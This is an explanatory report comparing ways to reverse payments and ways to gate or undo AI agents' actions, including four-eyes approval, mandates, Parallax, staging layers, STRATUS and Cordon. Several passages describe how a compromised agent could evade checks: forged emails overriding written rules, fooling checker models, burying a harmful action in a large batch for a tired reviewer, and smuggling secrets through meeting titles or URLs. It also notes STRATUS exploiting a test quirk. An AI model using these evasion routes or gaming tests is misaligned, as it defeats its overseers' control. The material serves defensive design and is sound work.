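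Recipients have some protection against improper reversals. If a company reverses a payment for a reason that Nacha does not permit, a consumer's bank can return the reversal up to 60 days later. A business's bank has only two banking days, presumably because Nacha expects businesses to watch their accounts more closely. For reckless or deliberate violations on a large scale, Nacha can impose fines of up to $500,000 per occurrence and order the company's bank to suspend the company.

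### Thirty minutes to cancel a remittance

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.34 Procedures for cancellation and refund of remittance transfers* lets people in the United States who send money abroad cancel within 30 minutes of paying. They don't have to give a reason, only enough information for the provider to find the transfer. The provider must refund everything, including its fees, within three business days. It must accept cancellations during those 30 minutes even if its office has closed, so an office that closes at 5 p.m. might stop taking payments at 4:30.

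The right ends early if the recipient collects the money or receives it in an account. A provider that can deliver the money in ten seconds therefore leaves the sender ten seconds to cancel, unless it chooses to wait. But while the right lasts, it is unusually reliable, because the provider still controls the money and does not have to ask the recipient to return it.

The regulator originally proposed 24 hours. Mondaq's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Finalizes Regulatory Scheme for Remittance Transfers* reports that the regulator settled on 30 minutes as the appropriate balance. The 30-minute rule doesn't cover transfers scheduled at least three business days ahead. Half an hour is enough time to spot a wrong name on the receipt, but a sender who learns of a fraud the next morning is too late to cancel.

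### Holds on deposited cheques

When someone deposits a cheque, their bank does not yet know whether the payer's bank will honour it. If their bank lets them withdraw the money at once and the cheque then bounces, it has to recover the money from them. US banks can reduce this risk by delaying withdrawals. The CFPB's *Availability of Funds and Collection of Checks (Regulation CC) Threshold Adjustments* (2024) sets the dollar thresholds for these delays for five years from July 2025. For many deposits, $275 must be available on the next business day. A bank may place a longer hold on the part of a day's deposits above $6,725 (Cornerstone League, *Reminder*, 2025).

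Unlike a chargeback, a hold delays honest customers as well as dishonest ones. The thresholds limit this delay by letting people have small sums quickly. If the cheque turns out to be bad, the hold lets the bank cancel a credit that the customer has not yet spent. The rule protects the bank that accepted the cheque more than the person who wrote it, although a payer who discovers a fraud also benefits if the money has not yet left the account.

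### Escrow

In *escrow*, a third party holds the buyer's money until the buyer and seller have met agreed conditions. The café owner could pay $900 to an escrow company, which would tell the wholesaler that the money had arrived. The wholesaler would ship the machine, the café owner would inspect and accept it, and the escrow company would release the money. The online marketplace Taobao began holding payments this way in 2003, when few Chinese shoppers had credit cards, and the service became Alipay.

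The agreement also has to cover what happens if the café owner does nothing. Usually the holder pays the seller after a fixed inspection period, since otherwise the café owner could keep the machine and block the payment by ignoring her email. If she rejects the machine and the wholesaler objects, a traditional escrow company generally doesn't decide who is right. It keeps the money until both sides sign the same instructions or a court or arbitrator issues an order. A marketplace is more likely to decide the dispute itself, using photographs, messages and shipping records.

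A programmed escrow handles part of the escrow process with code on a blockchain. The 2008 Bitcoin paper suggested that escrow could protect buyers whose payments were irreversible. In a common design, releasing the money takes digital signatures from two of three parties: the buyer, the seller and an arbitrator. If the buyer and seller agree, they can release it without the arbitrator. If they disagree, the arbitrator signs with one of them, but cannot take the money alone.

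A more automatic design uses a program on a blockchain to release the money when a courier's website reports delivery. It costs little to run, and neither side can get an exception. But the courier's record shows only that a box arrived. If the box contains the wrong goods, the program still pays, and the payment is as final as any other on that blockchain. A person holding the money can deal with a case that nobody foresaw when writing the agreement, but may be slow or dishonest, and the buyer and seller have to trust that person.

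### The design choices side by side

Each mechanism for reversing a payment needs someone with the power to use it, a time limit, a standard of proof, and someone to bear the risk while the payment can still be reversed.

| Mechanism | Window | Who can trigger reversal or hold back the money | Proof needed | Who carries the credit risk meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card authorisation hold | Until the merchant collects the money or the hold ends | The merchant, by cancelling | None | The issuer, which has approved the payment |
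| Visa chargeback | 120 days for fraud, up to 540 for undelivered goods | The issuer, usually after the cardholder complains | A claim that fits a listed ground, then evidence if the merchant contests it | The merchant, then the acquirer |
| ACH reversal | Five banking days from settlement | The sender or its bank | A permitted type of error | The sender |
| ACH return of an improper reversal | 60 days for consumers, two banking days for businesses | The receiving bank | For consumers, a written statement | The reversing company and its bank |
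| Remittance cancellation | 30 minutes, or less if the money arrives sooner | The sender | Enough detail to identify the transfer | The sender, who relies on the provider for a refund |
| Cheque hold | Depends on the amount and the reason for the hold | The depositor's bank | Grounds in the rules, such as a deposit above $6,725 | The bank, for any money it releases early |
| Escrow run by a person | Until the agreed condition or deadline | The buyer or seller, under the agreement | Whatever the agreement requires, such as photographs | Both sides, if the holder fails |
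| Programmed escrow | Until the condition in the code | Whoever holds the required keys or supplies the data | Digital signatures or a data feed | Both sides, if the code or data is wrong |

A long window is useful only if the money can still be recovered or someone solvent has promised to replace it. Visa can allow 120 days because the acquirer has made such a promise. A remittance provider can give a dependable refund within 30 minutes because the money hasn't reached the recipient. An ACH reversal has a window of several days but neither safeguard, so it is the least dependable mechanism in the table.

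### What could have saved the $18,400?

If the wholesaler's agent paid the forged account by ACH credit, the company could try a reversal. Nacha's *Reversals* (2021) lists a payment to an account other than the intended one as a permitted reason. This case doesn't fit perfectly, because the agent intended to use that account number, but the company meant to pay its supplier, so it has a reasonable case. A low balance in the thief's account would be a harder problem. Nacha requires the reversal to match the original amount, so the wholesaler has to request the full $18,400. If only $3,400 is left in the account, the bank can return the request for insufficient funds, and the wholesaler would have to negotiate separately for what remains.

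A card would have given much better protection. The wholesaler could argue that the thief, as the merchant on the transaction, had supplied nothing, though it couldn't honestly tell its bank that the payment was unauthorised, since its own agent made it with a card the company had provided. The wholesaler would have months to complain, and the thief's acquirer would have to cover the loss if the thief had disappeared. The thief would also have needed an account for accepting cards, which is harder to get than an ordinary bank account. Business cards do not all carry the same rights. Visa excludes payments with one business product, Commercial Choice Omni, from disputes over counterfeit and stolen cards. The real supplier would also have to accept cards, and at a fee of 2.5%, for example, it would give up $460 on this invoice.

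The wholesaler would have no right to cancel the payment as a remittance, even if the thief's account were abroad, because the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers (Regulation E)* gives that right to consumers, not businesses. If the thief had asked for a cheque sent to a new address, a US bank could have held back $11,675 of it, the part above the $6,725 threshold. The hold would help only if the bank chose to impose it and somebody noticed the fraud before the money was released.

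Escrow might well have paid the thief, because it usually releases the money once the goods have arrived, and in this case they had. A programmed escrow would have checked the delivery record and sent $18,400 to the account number the agent supplied. A human escrow agent would have done the same unless they also verified the account. To make the escrow safe, someone would have had to call the supplier on a known number, and the wholesaler could then have paid the supplier directly, without escrow.

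## The case for checking every action before it runs

Checking the account number before paying would have taken the wholesaler a ten-minute phone call and saved it $18,400. The supplier would have read out the real number to anyone who called, whereas the café owner had no way to confirm before paying that the espresso machine would arrive.

Some harm cannot be undone. A thief who has seen a list of open invoices keeps that information, and a single irrevocable Fedwire transfer can be as large as $999,999,999.99, according to the FDIC's *Wire Transfers* (2025), a guide for US bank examiners.

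If a payment is blocked, nobody has to recover the money. If the block was a mistake, an honest supplier is paid a day late. Suppose the call costs $8 of a clerk's time and catches nine out of ten wrong account numbers, and the wholesaler could recover nothing later. The call is then worthwhile on an $18,400 invoice if more than one in 2,070 such payments would otherwise go to the wrong account, but on a $40 invoice only if more than about one in five would.

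An approval also shows who took responsibility. Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that every action should trace back to a real person who set the agent's limits and can withdraw its authority at any time. Otherwise, he says, banks and merchants cannot reliably tell a legitimate purchase from one by a compromised agent. In the invoice fraud, the wholesaler could ask the clerk who approved the new account number what he had checked. But the clerk's approval means little if his screen showed only the supplier's name and the amount.

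### Four-eyes control in a bank

Banks have long applied this reasoning to wires. FFIEC's *Funds Transfer Operations (Wire Room)*, an older handbook for US bank examiners, describes the procedure. Suppose the wholesaler phones its bank and orders a wire. The bank records the call, verifies the caller's identity with a code word or by calling back, and confirms that the company lets the caller order payments. An operator, the *preparer*, types in the order. The software sends it to a second terminal, where another employee, the *approver*, checks that it is accurate and authorised. The bank sends the order to the Federal Reserve only after this check. Each message has a sequence number, so staff can tell later if a record is missing.

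The control fails if one person can both enter and approve a payment. The FDIC therefore has examiners check that nobody who can send wires holds more than one set of credentials. The administrators who set up users should not be able to make payments at all, since they could otherwise create a fake user to approve their own. The State of Michigan's *Wire Transfers* adds that whoever sends wires should not also reconcile the account statements, where an improper payment would show up.

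The amount of checking usually depends on the payment's value. Examiners look at dollar limits for customers and for each employee who enters or approves orders, and at the bank's procedures for new recipients. A bank might let one clerk release up to $2,000, require a second clerk for anything larger, and require a manager as well above $100,000. South Shore Bank's *Payments Approval* says that when a payment exceeds a set amount but needs no second approver, the person who started it may have to pass an extra identity check, such as entering a security code. The code helps confirm the employee's identity but doesn't verify the account number.

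Small organisations often relax the rule. FFIEC accepts that a small bank may struggle to separate these duties completely, and suggests rotating them and reviewing orders internally. Walden Mutual's *Dual Authorization User Guide* warns business customers that the account's administrator can create, submit and authorise a payment alone. If the wholesaler gives its agent the administrator's login, the agent can approve its own payments. Under four-eyes control, the agent should have a preparer's login, which lets it enter payments but not release them.

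### When two checks are better than one

Suppose the preparer misses 10% of wrong payments and the approver, working alone, would also miss 10%. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(preparer misses) × P(approver misses, given that the preparer missed)

If the approver's mistakes are independent of the preparer's, 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%, of bad payments get through. If both miss exactly the same payments, the approver catches nothing the preparer missed, and 10% still get through.

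Most pairs of checkers probably fall in between. In the table, each checker alone misses 100 of 1,000 wrong payments. Some of those are payments no checker can spot, and the checkers' other misses are unrelated to each other.

| Wrong payments that no checker can spot | Missed by two checkers | Missed by three checkers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 20 | 27 | 21 |
| 50 | 53 | 50 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

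When no checker can detect 50 of the payments, the second checker still cuts the misses from 100 to 53, but the third catches only three more. Adding a different source of information would help more than adding another person.

In the invoice fraud, the preparer and the approver might both check the payment against the supplier's record. The agent has already changed that record, so the numbers match, and additional approvers making the same check would also miss the fraud. A clerk who calls the supplier on a number from an old contract is using evidence the thief has not altered. The FDIC's list of controls includes reconciliation against independent information sources, presumably for this reason.

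### Prompts, lists and limits for agents

The simplest gate for an agent is a *permission prompt*. The software pauses before a tool call, shows the call to the user and continues only if the user agrees. This is four-eyes control with the agent as preparer. But Fokou (2026) points out in *PARALLAX* that an agent that needs constant approval saves its user little work.

An *allow-list* reduces the number of prompts by naming actions that may run without one. OpenParallax, Fokou's open-source agent, has a rule file in three parts. One blocks certain actions outright, such as reading the folder that holds the user's login keys. Another sends riskier actions, such as shell commands, for further checks, and the last lets the agent read and search files in its own workspace. Any action that matches no rule also gets further checks. The rules take less than a millisecond to apply and are easy to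 audit. However, they match only on the type of action and its target, so they don't distinguish a sensible edit to a permitted file from a ruinous one.

*Spending limits* cap the damage from payments that pass the other checks, but limits set per payee let the total rise with each new payee. If an agent may pay each of three suppliers up to $5,000 a month, it can spend $15,000 in all. Adding a fourth supplier raises the total to $20,000, although nobody has approved a higher amount. Dakota, whose software sets such limits for agents, therefore requires an overall ceiling on the amount or number of payments before a customer can add a payee.

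Where the developer puts a rule matters as much as its content. If the wholesaler writes "never pay an account less than thirty days old" into the agent's instructions, the model receives both the rule and the forged email as text, and a persuasive email may lead it to break the rule. If the payment software enforces the rule, it blocks the payment however the email is worded. Fokou calls reliance on written instructions the "prompt guardrail fallacy". However, in Fokou's preliminary tests, three models refused every harmful request with or without rules enforced outside the model, although a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, readily proposed deleting files.

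### What a payment mandate binds

The wholesaler can enforce rules in its own software, but an online shop cannot see them. AP2, Google's protocol for payments by agents, addresses this problem. According to its documentation, today's payment systems are built on the assumption that a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. AP2 replaces the click with a *mandate*, a digitally signed statement of what the user has authorised, which the merchant and the payment companies can verify. Google has since contributed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, according to FARIGATE, which makes software for verifying mandates.

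AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out two mandates for each purchase. Suppose the café owner asks an agent to buy the $900 espresso machine. The merchant sends the agent a signed checkout that lists the items and the price. The agent passes the details to a *trusted surface*, a screen run by ordinary code without a language model, where she sees the purchase and signs both mandates.

The *checkout mandate* goes to the merchant. It contains a *hash* of the checkout, a short code computed from the document's contents, which changes if anyone alters them. The *payment mandate* goes to the company that supplies her payment details, to the merchant's payment processor and, where there is one, to the card network. It names the payee, the amount and the payment method, and carries the same hash, so nobody can attach it to a different purchase. If the agent swaps the machine for another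 model after she signs, the hashes no longer match and the merchant must reject the order. *AP2 Mandates* (2026), part of a related shopping standard called the Universal Commerce Protocol, also requires an order without the mandates to fail once both sides have agreed to use them.

If the café owner wants the agent to buy while she is asleep, she signs *open* mandates, which set limits on the purchase instead of fixing its details. They also specify the cryptographic key the agent can use to sign the final mandates itself. The companies that receive the final mandates check them against her limits. AP2's *Payment Mandate* and *Checkout Mandate* define the main limits.

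| Limit the user can sign | What the receiving company checks |
|---|---|
| Allowed payees | The payee is on the list |
| Items | Everything in the basket matches a permitted item and quantity |
| Amount range | This payment lies between the minimum and the maximum |
| Budget | This payment and all earlier ones together stay within the total |
| Recurrence | Enough time has passed since the last payment, and the agent has not used up the permitted number |
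| Execution date | The payment falls within the permitted dates |
| Reference | The payment belongs to a purchase under the linked checkout mandate |

In the specification's worked example, a user authorizes an agent to buy one pair of limited-edition trainers from one merchant, for at most $200, within the next hour. Thirteen seconds later, the agent signs a payment of $199.

Ordinary code has to make all these comparisons, even at a company that uses language models elsewhere. Most need only the documents at hand, but checking the budget and recurrence limits requires a record of earlier payments. AP2 also forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one, so that it can't turn one permission into several purchases. The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the companies cannot rely on it to obey this rule and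 need their own records.

A mandate shows what the user agreed to, which may still be a mistake. The agent drafts the mandate, and the payee field holds an identifier, a name and sometimes a website, but no bank account number. AP2 is for shopping, not supplier invoices. If the wholesaler used a similar system and signed its list of payees before the forged email arrived, the list would block a payment to an unknown company. It would block a payment to the usual supplier at a new account only if it also fixed the account number.

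The mandates and their receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, although AP2 leaves others to handle disputes. The card industry is working on the same problem. EMVCo, which maintains the specifications for chip cards, has asked for comments on a draft framework for card payments by agents. The framework would let merchants, issuers and networks find out what a consumer had authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

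### Parallax: checks first, undo for what slips through

Parallax, a design from Fokou's April 2026 paper, combines many of these gates, using checks to prevent harm and undo to handle what the checks miss. It assumes that an attacker may already control the agent. OpenParallax therefore runs the language model in a process that cannot open files or use tools, and that can reach the internet only to contact the model's provider. That process can only propose actions to a second process, the *engine*, which holds the tools and the checks.

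The software first checks a proposed action against the rule file. If the rules do not decide whether the action may run, the software checks it against 37 patterns for known dangers and with a small trained classifier, either of which can block it. Doubtful cases go to a different language model from the agent's, which receives the proposed action but none of the conversation. If the case is still doubtful, the software asks the user and treats no reply within five minutes as a refusal. If any check crashes, the action does not run.

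Fokou wants the checks to be of different kinds so that they don't all fail on the same input. A hidden instruction that fools a language model is unlikely to also get past a fixed list of patterns. A second language model offers less protection because the same instruction might fool both. OpenParallax reduces that risk by withholding the conversation from the second model.

Undo is the last resort. Before the engine overwrites or deletes a file or changes a setting, a component called Chronicle saves a copy that the user can restore with a command. By default, Chronicle keeps up to 100 copies for up to 30 days. It can't recall an email or undo a request to another company's system, so Fokou recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect outsiders.

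To test the checks, Fokou fed harmful tool calls straight into the engine, as if an attacker had taken over the agent. The default settings stopped 277 of 280, and stricter settings stopped all of them but also blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions. Fokou had added rules to close gaps found in earlier testing, so the system may do worse against unfamiliar attacks. The experiments measured blocking, false alarms and delay, but not whether Chronicle could restore what an attack had destroyed, so they support the checks more than the combination of checks and recovery.

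### Harm made up of harmless steps

The main objection to checking each action is that actions that pass individually may be harmful in combination. CGI's *Miscellaneous Vendor Limits*, a page of instructions for accounting software, describes how the software can cap what an office pays an occasional supplier. The software adds up the lines under the same legal name within one transaction and reports an error if the total is over the cap. It doesn't add up separate transactions, which CGI leaves to workflow monitoring and later reports. With a cap of $5,000, four separate payments of $4,600 would pass, for a total of $18,400.

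Agents can combine different tools in the same way. In Fokou's example, an agent reads a file of passwords, writes them into a web address and opens it, which sends the passwords to whoever runs the site. Each step looks routine on its own, as in the invoice fraud.

Supporters of gates reply that a check can take earlier actions into account. When harm adds up over several actions, a running total is enough. AP2's budget limit works this way, and CGI's gap would close if the software kept one total for each supplier. When the harm comes from moving information, the software can label the data. OpenParallax marks the contents of a password file as restricted when the agent reads it. The label stays with the contents through any number of later steps, and the engine blocks any attempt to send them to the internet. The wholesaler could use labels to flag untrusted data, marking any account number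 that arrived by email as unverified and blocking payments to it until someone rings the supplier.

Fokou acknowledges that OpenParallax's labels will miss sensitive content that matches none of its rules. OpenParallax also has trouble with programs that the agent writes, because the engine checks the step that saves the program and the command that starts it but does not analyse the code before it runs.

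A fuller reply is to show the checker the whole history. Before approving the $18,400 payment, a clerk would see that the account number was two days old and had come from an email. The clerk might still have approved the first step, but only needs to stop the payment to prevent the loss. Similarly, if an agent deletes a backup on Monday, while the original still exists, a checker who sees that deletion in the history can stop the agent from deleting the original on Friday.

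An AI checker that reads the history also reads the attacker's words, so the forged email may mislead it too. Fokou instead gave the checking model no history, which protects it from gradual persuasion but leaves it unable to judge some ambiguous actions. All three attacks that got past the default settings did so because this model misjudged them. One was a request to a web address that looked like a plausible validation service. A compromise would be to give the checker a log of facts, such as which tool changed the account number and when, but not the text of the email.

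The checker also needs a history that covers every system the agent uses. If the agent edits the supplier's record in the accounting software and pays through the bank's website, the bank sees only an authorised customer paying $18,400 to a new account. It can't tell that the supplier had a different account number two days earlier.

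## The case for building undo and staging into the agent's environment

Checking an action before it runs requires predicting what it will do. If an agent proposes a forty-line script to sort 3,000 photographs by date, reading the script closely enough to predict its effects may take more time than the agent saved. Supporters of undo would instead run the script, look at the folder, and put everything back if the result is wrong.

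### Judging results instead of proposals

In *GoEx*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave the first full statement of this position for language-model agents. They argue that checking an action's outcome is often much easier than checking the proposed action, because people find code hard to understand. They also doubt that developers can test such an agent thoroughly in advance. A model's output is unpredictable, and the company that supplies the model may keep changing it, so a fixed set of tests can't cover everything the agent might do.

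When an agent acts before anyone checks, the GoEx software protects against mistakes by providing undo where it can. Elsewhere it relies on *damage confinement*, which limits what the agent can reach. For example, a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not want the agent to have access to a bank account. GoEx searches the user's request for the name of a service and supplies the login for that service only. If the request mentions only Slack, an office messaging service, the agent's code can't reach the bank. This would not have helped the wholesaler, whose agent needs bank access to do its job.

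Patil and colleagues accept that checking the result is not always better than checking how it was produced. Tasting a cake is probably a better test than reading the recipe, but with an audit report it may be better to check how the auditor produced it. The invoice fraud is more like the audit report, because the payment looks correct and only the source of the account number reveals the fraud.

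The GoEx paper presents a design but doesn't measure how often people spot a bad result or how often undo succeeds. Its claim that results are easier to judge is plausible for photographs but doubtful for payments.

Columbia University's DAPLab, which studies data systems for agents, concludes that the environment has to guarantee a limit on the damage an agent can do, even if agents improve. An agent's benefits build up gradually as it saves labour, but the damage it does can be sudden and has no clear upper limit, so an owner who fears one ruinous mistake may not be reassured by a model that makes it half as often. Databases and file systems were also designed when their users were people, who act slowly and with some judgement.

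### Sends become drafts

In *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, Michael Chen proposes a layer of software between the agent and every outside service it uses. (An API is the interface one program uses to give commands to another.) When the agent tries to send an email, the layer saves a draft. It moves items to the trash instead of deleting them, holds Slack messages in a queue, and adds meetings to the calendar as tentative. Requests to read data go through immediately. Purchases, permanent deletions and other actions that the layer can't make reversible wait for a person's approval.

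Michael Chen's main example is an agent that helps with recruiting. In one session it reads 15 emails, writes eight replies, schedules three interviews, updates the status of five candidates and writes a summary for the hiring manager. Everything except reading the emails, 17 actions in all, waits for a reviewer, who can approve all of the actions, reject some or edit them. The agent also tries to delete the file of a candidate who has withdrawn, and the layer blocks that separately. He estimates that the reviewer would need three to five minutes for an hour of the agent's work.

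He compares this to a branch in Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their code. A programmer can change anything on a branch, and a colleague reviews the changes before they join the main version. Programmers generally don't see this as a restriction. Staging could also lead owners to give agents more access, since someone who would never let an agent send email unsupervised may let it write drafts.

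He acknowledges that the proposal has drawbacks. Reviewing 20 routine actions might take two to five minutes, or roughly 5–10% of the time the agent saved, though these figures are guesses. An email the agent writes at 2 p.m. may not go out until 3 p.m., which is too late for some purposes. Developers also have to build a separate connection for each service. Gmail already has drafts, but a customer database such as Salesforce may not support tentative updates, in which case the developer has to keep a shadow copy of the records and replay the changes on approval. He thinks AI-written code will make these connections cheaper to build, as will the imitation versions of office software that AI companies already buy for training their models.

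A harder problem is that the agent may lose track of what has happened. Suppose it writes a message quoting a customer a price, which is held for review, and then writes a second message that refers to the first. If the reviewer rejects the first and approves the second, the customer receives a reference to an offer that never arrived. The staging layer can show the model which actions are still pending, which complicates the model's task, or it can let the model carry on as if everything had succeeded and sort out the contradictions whenever a reviewer rejects something.

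Staging also gives an attacker something new to exploit. An agent controlled by an attacker could submit many harmless actions until the reviewer stops reading closely, then include a harmful one in a large batch. It could also hide a secret in the title of an ordinary-looking meeting. Once the reviewer approves the meeting and the guests see the title, nobody can take the secret back.

Companies already sell parts of this. Rubrik, a backup company, launched Agent Rewind in 2025. Virtualization Review's *Rubrik Hits Undo on AI Agent Mistakes* (2025) repeats the company's examples of the problems it is meant to fix, including an agent that cut the link between a deal and a customer's account without alerting anyone. Michael Chen points out that Agent Rewind restores files, databases and settings after a mistake but doesn't hold back emails or messages, so it covers only part of what his layer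 would do.

### Where the techniques come from

Most of the techniques are older than language models. Databases group changes into *transactions*, which take effect together or not at all, and in 1983 Haerder and Reuter surveyed the methods for recovering from failed ones. Brown and Patterson's "Undo for Operators" (2003) describes an email server that its operator could rewind to before a mistake, repair, and update by replaying the mail that had arrived since. The Australian research centre NICTA (2013) worked on an "undo button" for people who run systems on Amazon's cloud, where deleting a virtual disk meant losing everything on it.

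Researchers have been slow to build undo into agent systems. Ding and colleagues surveyed 435 works on long-running agents and found that only 27 offer any way to roll back.

### Snapshots

Restoring a snapshot is the most direct technique. *AgentRewind* takes a snapshot at each model decision, lets the agent choose which one to return to, and rewinds the agent's context and files together.

One of the tests shows why rewinding can be better than repairing the damage. An agent had to fix an astronomy library and then catalogue a set of images, including six that the library's developers had broken on purpose. It fixed the library but ran the cataloguing program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six broken images with valid ones. An agent without rewind made new broken images, but they didn't match the originals. Another went back to the beginning each time, which restored the images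 but discarded the repairs to the library, and it never finished the job in 26 attempts. The agent with rewind returned to just before it ran the program, kept its repairs, and used the right setting.

Across 82 engineering tasks, rewind raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 62.2% to 87.8%. Rewinding the model's text but not the files lowered the rate to 43.9%, well below the result without rewind. An agent seems to do worse when the record of its actions is removed from its text but their effects remain.

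The same team built the 82 tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which other researchers built, the gain was smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%. The team also tried replacing rewind with a safety check on every action, and with GPT-5.4 the check did markedly worse than no check. These tests measure task completion rather than harm prevented, so they support undo more as a way to get work done than as a replacement for safety checks. The snapshots cover only the working folder and can't reverse a request to an outside service.

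Undo also requires choosing which snapshot to restore. Going back too far discards good work, and not going back far enough leaves the problem in place. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* has a second model review the run on a schedule and whenever the agent requests a rollback. If the reviewer agrees that a rollback is needed, the system looks for the latest snapshot without the problem. This raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points over other methods.

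### Inverse actions and sagas

Snapshots require control over where the data is stored. The wholesaler can copy its own database, but not Slack's. For outside services, GoEx looks for an *inverse action*, a command that cancels the effect of an earlier one. If it has no inverse on file, it has the language model write one and records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues admit that a new inverse isn't guaranteed to work the first time. Developers who need more certainty can restrict the agent to commands whose inverses they have checked themselves.

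Undo commands are easy to get slightly wrong. If an agent sent three Slack messages, for example, the undo command has to delete those same three. Other actions, such as changing an account number, can't be undone unless the software saved the old value.

GoEx has two ways to make a database change reversible. It can make the change immediately and keep ready an inverse operation that undoes it, already tested on a small imitation of the database. Or it can hold the transaction open until the user decides whether to keep the change. Holding the transaction open guarantees that GoEx can restore the database to its earlier state, but other users may have to wait. Using an inverse lets them keep working, but the undo might fail.

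A *saga*, a database pattern from 1987, extends undo from single steps to a whole job by pairing each step with another that compensates for it. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this pattern to groups of language-model agents. If agents book a flight and a hotel but can't get a train, the software cancels the hotel and then the flight. SagaLLM also records the dependencies between steps to work out what a failure affects, and it uses separate agents to check the work because language models are unreliable at finding their own errors.

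Each step of a saga takes effect immediately, and outsiders can see it. The hotel may turn away another guest before the agent cancels, and it may charge a cancellation fee. Chang and Geng accept this loosening of the usual database guarantees because a long job can't keep everyone else locked out until it finishes. A saga also compensates only when something fails. In the invoice fraud every step succeeded, so compensation would not have started.

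### Working copies, delayed deletion and outboxes

Agents can also work on a copy, which the owner merges into the original if the result looks good. Git does this for code, and Michael Chen notes that the database company Neon does it for whole databases. Merging is the difficult part. If a clerk corrects a supplier's phone number in the original while the agent is editing the same supplier in the copy, the merge has to keep both changes. If they both edited the same field, somebody has to choose between the edits. DAPLab, which has built a test called BranchBench for making and managing such copies, says current systems don't do this very well for agents.

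*Delayed deletion* uses fewer resources. It moves a file to the trash and removes it for good only after a fixed time. Google Calendar, for instance, keeps deleted events for 30 days. This works for most mistakes, but the delay is a problem when the owner needs the data gone, as with a leaked password or a customer's request for erasure.

None of these techniques can recall a message that someone has read. An *outbox* holds messages, payments and other external actions until a person or an automated process releases them. It doesn't undo anything, which makes it the least ambitious of the techniques, but it is the only one that would have kept the wholesaler's list of open invoices from the thief.

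### STRATUS: reverse any repair that makes things worse

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) built *STRATUS*, a system that repairs faults in cloud services without human help. This is a demanding use of undo because the repairs change a live service, and a bad repair can take a slow website offline. The system's detection agent and diagnosis agent can only read the cloud service's state. A mitigation agent makes repairs, and an undo agent reverses the ones that fail.

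To decide whether a repair has failed, STRATUS gives each state s of the service a severity score:

μ(s) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|

Here |A| is the number of active alerts, |V| the number of broken service commitments, such as a promised response time, and |L| the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are positive, and a complete outage has infinite severity. The mitigation agent records the current state, runs up to 20 commands, and measures the severity again. If the severity has not increased, the repair stays. Otherwise the undo agent restores the recorded state.

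STRATUS lets only one agent make changes at a time. It keeps a repair only if the severity stays the same or falls, and otherwise returns to the earlier state. The severity after any number of repairs therefore can't exceed its starting level, a property Chen, Pan and colleagues call *transactional no-regression*.

In one illustration of STRATUS, a service starts at severity 15. The agent shuts the service down, installs a patch and restarts it. Severity rises to 22 during this work but ends at 11, so the patch stays. In another, the agent installs a faulty version, severity climbs to 24 and then 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15. The guarantee doesn't cover the levels in between because the other agents never see them. The service's customers do experience them, so a repair that STRATUS reverses may still have caused a short outage.

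Before each command, STRATUS saves the state of whatever the command will change. To undo a repair, it restores the saved states one by one, starting with the latest. Cloud platforms such as Kubernetes make this fairly easy, because an operator describes the desired state of the system and the platform brings it about, so going back means submitting an old description. STRATUS blocks commands that can't be undone or replaces them with ones that can. For example, when the agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves it to a backup disk instead.

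The proof assumes that undo always restores the earlier state exactly. Chen, Pan and colleagues say that this is hard to achieve for every possible change, especially when the service interacts with outside systems. The rule also catches only harm that the score measures. A payment to the wrong account sets off no alert and leaves every machine healthy, so a similar rule in the wholesaler's office would not have undone it.

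They tested STRATUS on two sets of simulated cloud failures, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. On the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab it solved nine, while the best competing agent solved six. They also ran it with parts switched off:

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved (of 13) |
|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 |
| Retries from wherever the last attempt ended | 3 |
| Retries after undoing the last attempt | 9 |

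Retrying with undo solved seven more problems, while retrying without it solved only one more, because each failed repair left the service in a worse state for the next. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but the difference is large and the explanation makes sense. But STRATUS averaged about 13 and a half minutes and 88 cents per problem, compared with under four minutes and 21 cents for the best competitor.

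The results on the other set, ITBench, are less convincing. STRATUS solved 50% of its 18 problems, against 9.2% for the competing agent. But in eight of them it took advantage of a quirk in the test that made faults disappear when the agent restarted the failing parts. Chen, Pan and colleagues say this may not work on real faults. Members of the team also helped build both sets of problems.

Newer tests suggest that cloud repair remains difficult. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) sends agents a continuous stream of overlapping faults, and the best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. The agents often located a fault but rarely fixed it in time. Some companies use agents for this work in production, but *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that every report of this comes from the company that built the agent.

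### Cordon: prepare, validate, then commit or abort

STRATUS changes the live system and reverses the changes that go wrong. Cordon (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the agent's changes away from the live system until the end of the task.

While the agent works, Cordon *prepares* its actions. Changes to files go into a shadow copy, and the agent reads from that copy, so it sees its own edits although nobody else does. Emails, payments and other external actions go into an outbox. Cordon also records *lineage*, meaning which pieces of information influenced which later actions. It then *validates* the whole task against the owner's rules. If the task passes, Cordon *commits* it by copying the file changes to the real system and releasing the outbox. If not, it *aborts* the task, discarding the shadow copy and cancelling whatever is still in the outbox. Chen, Dong and colleagues write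 the condition as

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

A task may commit only if it complies with the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the owner's policy, all of its external effects are still being held, and Cordon can still reverse its writes and deletions. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes a similar rule, in which a task that fails its conditions is rolled back or compensated for.

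The main example is an agent that investigates an outage. It reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log, and prepares a Slack message for the engineers on duty. Each step is normal. A filter that searches the message for the key may find nothing, because the summary has changed the wording. Cordon's lineage record still connects the message to the log, so the validation step can block it.

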